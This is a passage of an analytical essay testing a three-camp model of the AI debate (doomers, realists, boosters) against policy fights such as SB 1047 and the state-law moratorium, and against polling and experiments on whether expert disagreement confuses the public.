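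LeCun, one of the most prominent boosters, doubted that AGI was near, so on the question about AGI he would probably have voted with the realists. One reader thought that expecting AGI soon sounded like a "doomer only position". LeCun's opponents in Toronto disagreed about his view. Bengio listed him among the experts who thought that AI smarter than people could come in a few years, while Tegmark said only that LeCun had shortened his estimate a bit and should speak for himself. In a later conversation, reproduced in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun again doubted that current language models were the way forward.

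Altman and Andreessen answer Long's question about spending vastly more on alignment differently, so it also splits the boosters if Altman counts as one. Long did not predict how the realists would answer. Lewis Smith, the commenter who had raised Altman's case, thought people who said no would probably deny that "the alignment problem" was a coherent thing to solve. Bender and Hanna might well agree with them. If so, Altman would side with the doomers against everyone else.

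### How much of the rule is arithmetic?

If each camp is united and every question has a yes or no answer, the three camps can answer in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. In two of these they all agree, and in the other six, two camps oppose the third. Each camp is on its own in two of the six, once saying yes and once saying no.

If an important issue is one that the camps disagree about, Long's rule must hold, as it would for any three groups that disagree on a yes-or-no question. Even if each camp answered by tossing a coin, two would oppose the third three quarters of the time.

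The arithmetic depends on there being two answers and three camps. If each camp can choose among three answers, such as "too strict", "about right" and "aimed at the wrong risk", there are 27 possible patterns. The camps all agree in three of them, split two against one in 18, and give three different answers in six. They give three different answers on the AI Act, which Long's yes-or-no wording hid. If there are still only two answers but company leaders such as Altman and Amodei count as a fourth camp, the camps can disagree in 14 ways, six of which are two-against-two splits.

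But Long also made two claims that do not follow from there being three camps, and both can be tested against real disputes. The first is that all three pairings occur. If doomers and boosters never agreed against realists, and realists and boosters never agreed against doomers, the boosters would face everyone else and the debate would have two sides. The second is that each camp stays united, because "two against one" means little if half of one camp has joined the other side.

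### Three disputes over what governments should do

Long thought that getting the camps to cooperate would be a big challenge and might not happen at all. One reader suggested that doomers and realists could start with rules on autonomous weapons, which might select victims by skin colour, and then extend the rules step by step to AI that designs weapons and AI that designs other AI. Another replied that doomers would find this a distraction, because a superintelligence could kill people with or without such weapons. An objection from the realists' side was that much alignment research tries to make AI controllable, so if it succeeds, doomers may have built a superweapon for the people realists fear. Someone answered that alignment researchers want AI to serve the values of the general public and would not hand it to a president, but a realist would ask who could stop the president from taking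 it.

In the first big test, California's SB 1047, doomers and realists sided against boosters, as Long would have predicted. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported it. So did Marcus, with reservations, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members worry more about losing control of their faces and voices than about extinction. Andreessen's investment firm and Meta opposed it, as did LeCun (his opposition is also recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun*).

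Several people and organisations, however, did not take the position expected of their camp. Elon Musk supported the bill even though he owned an AI company. Leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement, but OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Mozilla, a nonprofit that usually criticises large technology companies, worried about the bill's effect on open-source developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it targeted the largest models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. His objection was close to one a realist would make, though the veto was the outcome the boosters wanted.

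The attempt to block state AI laws produced the same pairing within a wider coalition. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on such laws as part of a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. AI safety groups opposed the moratorium alongside children's advocates, civil rights organisations and forty state attorneys general. Amodei called the moratorium too blunt, while OpenAI had asked for federal preemption earlier in the year.

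The China hawks, whom Long grouped with the realists, split over the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win the AI race, while Steve Bannon, who is at least as hostile to China, campaigned against the moratorium because he distrusted the technology companies. President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in December 2025, but an executive order cannot repeal them, and in March 2026 his administration was again asking Congress for a national standard.

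The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, divided people differently. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed, and so did Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry. Boosters opposed the idea. Realists who consider superintelligence a fantasy had little reason to ban it, and signing would have lent support to a forecast they reject. The computer scientist Cal Newport suggests a reason they might sign anyway. He argues in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning the race will care less about the damage they do along the way. A realist could therefore want to stop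 the race to build superintelligence without believing that anyone will build it.

Doomers and boosters did not unite against the realists in any of these disputes. They agree that very powerful AI may be close, which is enough to put them on the same side in a debate, but to support the same law they would also have to agree on what to do about it.

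## Does a three-sided debate confuse the public?

Long argued that the AI debate confuses the public because people are used to debates with two sides. In *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, he compared AI with abortion, gun control and immigration. He admitted that those debates have nuances, but thought the public sees each as having two sides, with most experts on one or the other. On AI, the experts seem to talk past each other. Two of them side against a third and then disagree with each other on the next question, which looks like a series of "temporary alliances" to an observer who expects two sides.

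### An argument about an iceberg

In a reply to a reader, Long described the kind of discussion he had in mind:

1. A and B both say that AI poses real risks that the public doesn't understand.
2. A, a doomer, says that all other risks pale beside extinction. The ship is heading for an iceberg, so it is pointless to discuss injustices between first-class and third-class passengers.
3. B, a realist, says that extinction is very remote, if not impossible. Talk of it is science fiction and obscures real problems, such as AI spreading propaganda or denying deserving people loans and jobs.
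4. A and B argue vigorously, each accusing the other of wasting time on unimportant issues.

Long suggested that the public "throws up its hands" because the experts can't seem to agree on the basics. He thought A and B were both arguing in good faith. He called the idea a "hypothesis/theory/argument" and offered no data on whether the public was confused or why.

Long's example involves only two critics, who agree that AI is dangerous but fight over which danger matters. Their argument would be just as baffling if boosters didn't exist. Long attributes the confusion to the number of sides, but his example suggests that it comes from quarrelling between people who ought to be allies. Either explanation could be right without the other.

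AI also differs from gun control in a way that Long didn't mention. American voters who know little about guns can follow a political party's position. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2025 that views of AI were not as polarised as views of climate science, "at least not yet". The debate may be hard to follow because the parties haven't taken sides, regardless of how many positions the experts hold.

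The AI ethics and AI safety communities do quarrel. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes how Scott Aaronson found out. Aaronson, a quantum computing expert, took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. Only months before a talk that November, he had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. He then learned that the two communities "despise each other". If Aaronson hadn't noticed, most people probably hadn't either. Long expected such quarrels to confuse the public, but hearing about this one seems to have cleared up Aaronson's confusion.

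Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies are mostly with the safety side, had expected each group to tell the other to be quiet. He found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, and that safety researchers hardly ever objected to ethicists' work. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists complaints in both directions. One is the safety researchers' worry that dealing only with algorithmic harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, so Long's iceberg image was only a slight exaggeration.

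### The companies' message as a rival explanation

Lewis Smith, the commenter who had asked where the company leaders belonged, instead attributed the public's confusion to OpenAI and Anthropic's argument that AI is very risky and we should build it very fast. He called this "easily the most confusing argument" and accepted that clever people could defend it, but thought it sounded insane to everyone else. By contrast, Yudkowsky's basic point, that it seems dangerous to build things smarter than you, is easy to grasp, and many people already agree with the realists that big technology companies are bad.

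If Smith is right, the number of camps hardly matters. Most of the messages are simple, and the strange one comes from people whose views get unusually wide public attention.

The evidence on the companies' message is thin. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll that suggests most Americans now believe AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. So people don't seem to dismiss the first half of the message as insane. It is less clear whether they can make sense of the second half, which has been changing. By autumn 2026 some company leaders were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, which is easier to reconcile with their warnings than what they said in 2023.

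### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

The realist in Long's exchange says that talk of extinction obscures real problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. Studies 1 and 3 recruited Americans, and Study 2 recruited equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In Study 1, the researchers asked participants what AI was capable of causing. In Study 2, they asked how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in Study 3 they asked all three questions.

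The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | First result | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
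| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Only the fall in perceived impact supports the realist, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test. None of the Study 3 effects was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of which headlines they read.

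Two earlier studies that Häggström cites support the same conclusion. In a 2023 experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to work on ethical problems. Grunewald found that several measures of attention to AI ethics rose after the open letters about extinction in spring 2023, though other things could have caused the increase.

So A and B may be fighting over attention that the public is willing to give to both. This makes their argument look as wasteful as Long thought, but it also suggests that ordinary people can keep the two kinds of risk apart. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't test his main claim, because each participant read only one kind of headline, nobody saw experts attack each other, and confusion wasn't measured. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that experiments on individuals also can't show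 whether talk of extinction diverts funding or regulators' time.

### What the polls can and cannot show

Americans gave clearer and less divided answers in recent polls about AI than we might expect from a confused public. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. If both figures are close to 80 per cent, at least six in ten Americans must hold both views. About half also put a high priority on promoting innovation.

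Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Long classifies people by their greatest worry, which would make much of the public realists who are also concerned about extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a public that is optimistic about scientific advances, worried about jobs, and in favour of slowing AI down without stopping it. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025 also found that people saw both risks and benefits.

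Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent want more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and only 12 per cent want less. Among Democrats, 74 per cent want more, as do 61 per cent of Republicans. When asked who should regulate AI, people put most trust in independent experts outside government and the industry. This is a difficulty for Long, because people who had given up on quarrelling experts would be unlikely to want them in charge. However, the alternatives were politicians and AI companies, so the answer may show only that people trust experts more than either of those.

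Still, someone can want more regulation and be confused about the debate. "More regulation" could mean a ban on superintelligence or an audit of hiring software, and Long's camps disagree about which is needed. These polls were also taken two or three years after his essay, so people had time to form opinions in between. They make it hard to believe that the public has given up on the subject now, but they are weak evidence of how well it understood the experts in 2023.

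Campaigners have noticed that public worry about AI has led to little action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and see no link between extinction and their own lives. They found that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. People who seem indifferent to the AI debate may therefore understand it but find one part of it too remote or unpleasant to dwell on.

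### When experts contradict each other

The evidence most favourable to Long comes from research on diet. *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers* reports a British survey in which people who had seen more conflicting advice on television tended to be more confused. Confused people were more prone to "backlash", a general hostility to dietary advice, and those who felt this backlash ate less fruit and fewer vegetables. This is close to the sequence Long describes, including people giving up, although the survey can't establish what caused what. *Conflictive Uncertainty*, a review of such research, describes a similar loss of trust when apparently credible sources disagreed about vaccines.

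That review defines conflicting information as logically inconsistent claims, and the claims of Long's two experts are only partly inconsistent. AI could both threaten human survival and unfairly deny people loans. A and B contradict each other about how likely extinction is, but much of the rest of their dispute is about priorities, which the diet research doesn't cover.

Who is disagreeing may also matter. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a little over 100 people in each. Participants read short news stories in which a scientist made a claim, such as that moonlit nights lure northern black swifts above 4,000 metres, and someone else called the finding debatable. They trusted the scientist less when the critic was an expert in the same field. Except in a sample of psychology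 students, it made little difference whether the critic had a vested interest. If this carries over to AI, disputes between qualified people damage trust more than other disputes, and a booster with money at stake can damage it about as much as a disinterested critic. But every story contained a disagreement, so the experiments can't show how disagreement affects trust compared with no disagreement.

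Agreement among experts seems to influence people. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found in two preregistered experiments that messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. But this result doesn't directly address Long's claim, which is about understanding rather than support.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could show one group Long's exchange, a second group the same two experts making their points without attacking each other, and a third group the exchange with a booster added, then ask everyone what the experts agree on. If the second group did much better than the first, the quarrelling would be the problem, and if the third did much worse than the first, Long would be right that the number of sides confuses people.

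### Would naming the camps help?

Long argues that people should be taught the three camps because they explain the strange partnerships. As evidence, he says the scheme helped him make sense of the Munk Debate. His account is believable, but he is only one listener and he invented the scheme.

Morris (2026), in *VET*, offers a newer guide for the same audience. It sorts what people say about AI into four narratives, called Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy, based on whether the statements are positive or negative, how capable the speakers think AI is, and how fast they expect progress. Because Morris sorts statements rather than people, Altman and Amodei appear under both Hype, for their optimistic essays, and Doom, for signing the extinction statement.

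The main reason to be wary of any such guide comes from Bristow and colleagues, who write that political scientists have long seen the sorting of opinions into mutually exclusive groups as a risk factor for destructive conflict. Such sorting makes people easier to stereotype and leaves less room for anyone whose views cut across the groups. It also reduces the number of "surprising validators", people who say when they agree with the other side and so help each group understand the other. Bristow and colleagues were so worried about spreading stereotypes of ethics and safety researchers that they advised readers in a hurry to skip the pages describing those stereotypes.

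They were attacking the idea of two camps, but adding a third would not satisfy them, since they also count security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people in poorer countries. Long's camps are also mutually exclusive, because a person has only one greatest worry. But in his framework an opponent on one question may be an ally on the next, and learning this should make people less tribal. Readers may still remember only the labels, not the alliances. Field observed that the online debate was already turning tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. The essay on Schneier on Security also describes three factions, but it follows its account of the doomsayers' fears with Elon Musk's reported wish to limit the right to vote to parents, which would lead a newcomer to dislike that faction.

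Familiar labels can also hide the main disagreement. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, complains that few people called doomers think humanity is doomed, and that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". He thinks most opponents of the so-called doomers are sceptical about superintelligence, whether they worry about algorithmic bias or hope to get rich from start-ups. This puts many of Long's realists and boosters in one group. His division is probably more useful than Long's for someone deciding what to think about extinction.

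Long doubted that the camps would work together, even if outsiders learned to tell them apart. When a reader asked about cooperation, he called this "the depressing answer". Häggström thinks that ethics and safety researchers are natural allies against those who want to race ahead. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who told them in 2022 to "get on the same side right away", because AI companies couldn't control their own systems and neither group would get what it wanted until the companies could. Bristow and colleagues add that both groups distrust the companies and support many of the same policies. Before cooperating, some ethicists would want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits those companies, whether or not the risk is real.

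Häggström's essay also shows why Long was pessimistic. Before calling on the two groups to unite, Häggström speculates that ethicists dismiss extinction partly because their politics makes it hard for them to understand a risk that would kill everyone equally. Few ethicists will be more willing to cooperate after reading that.
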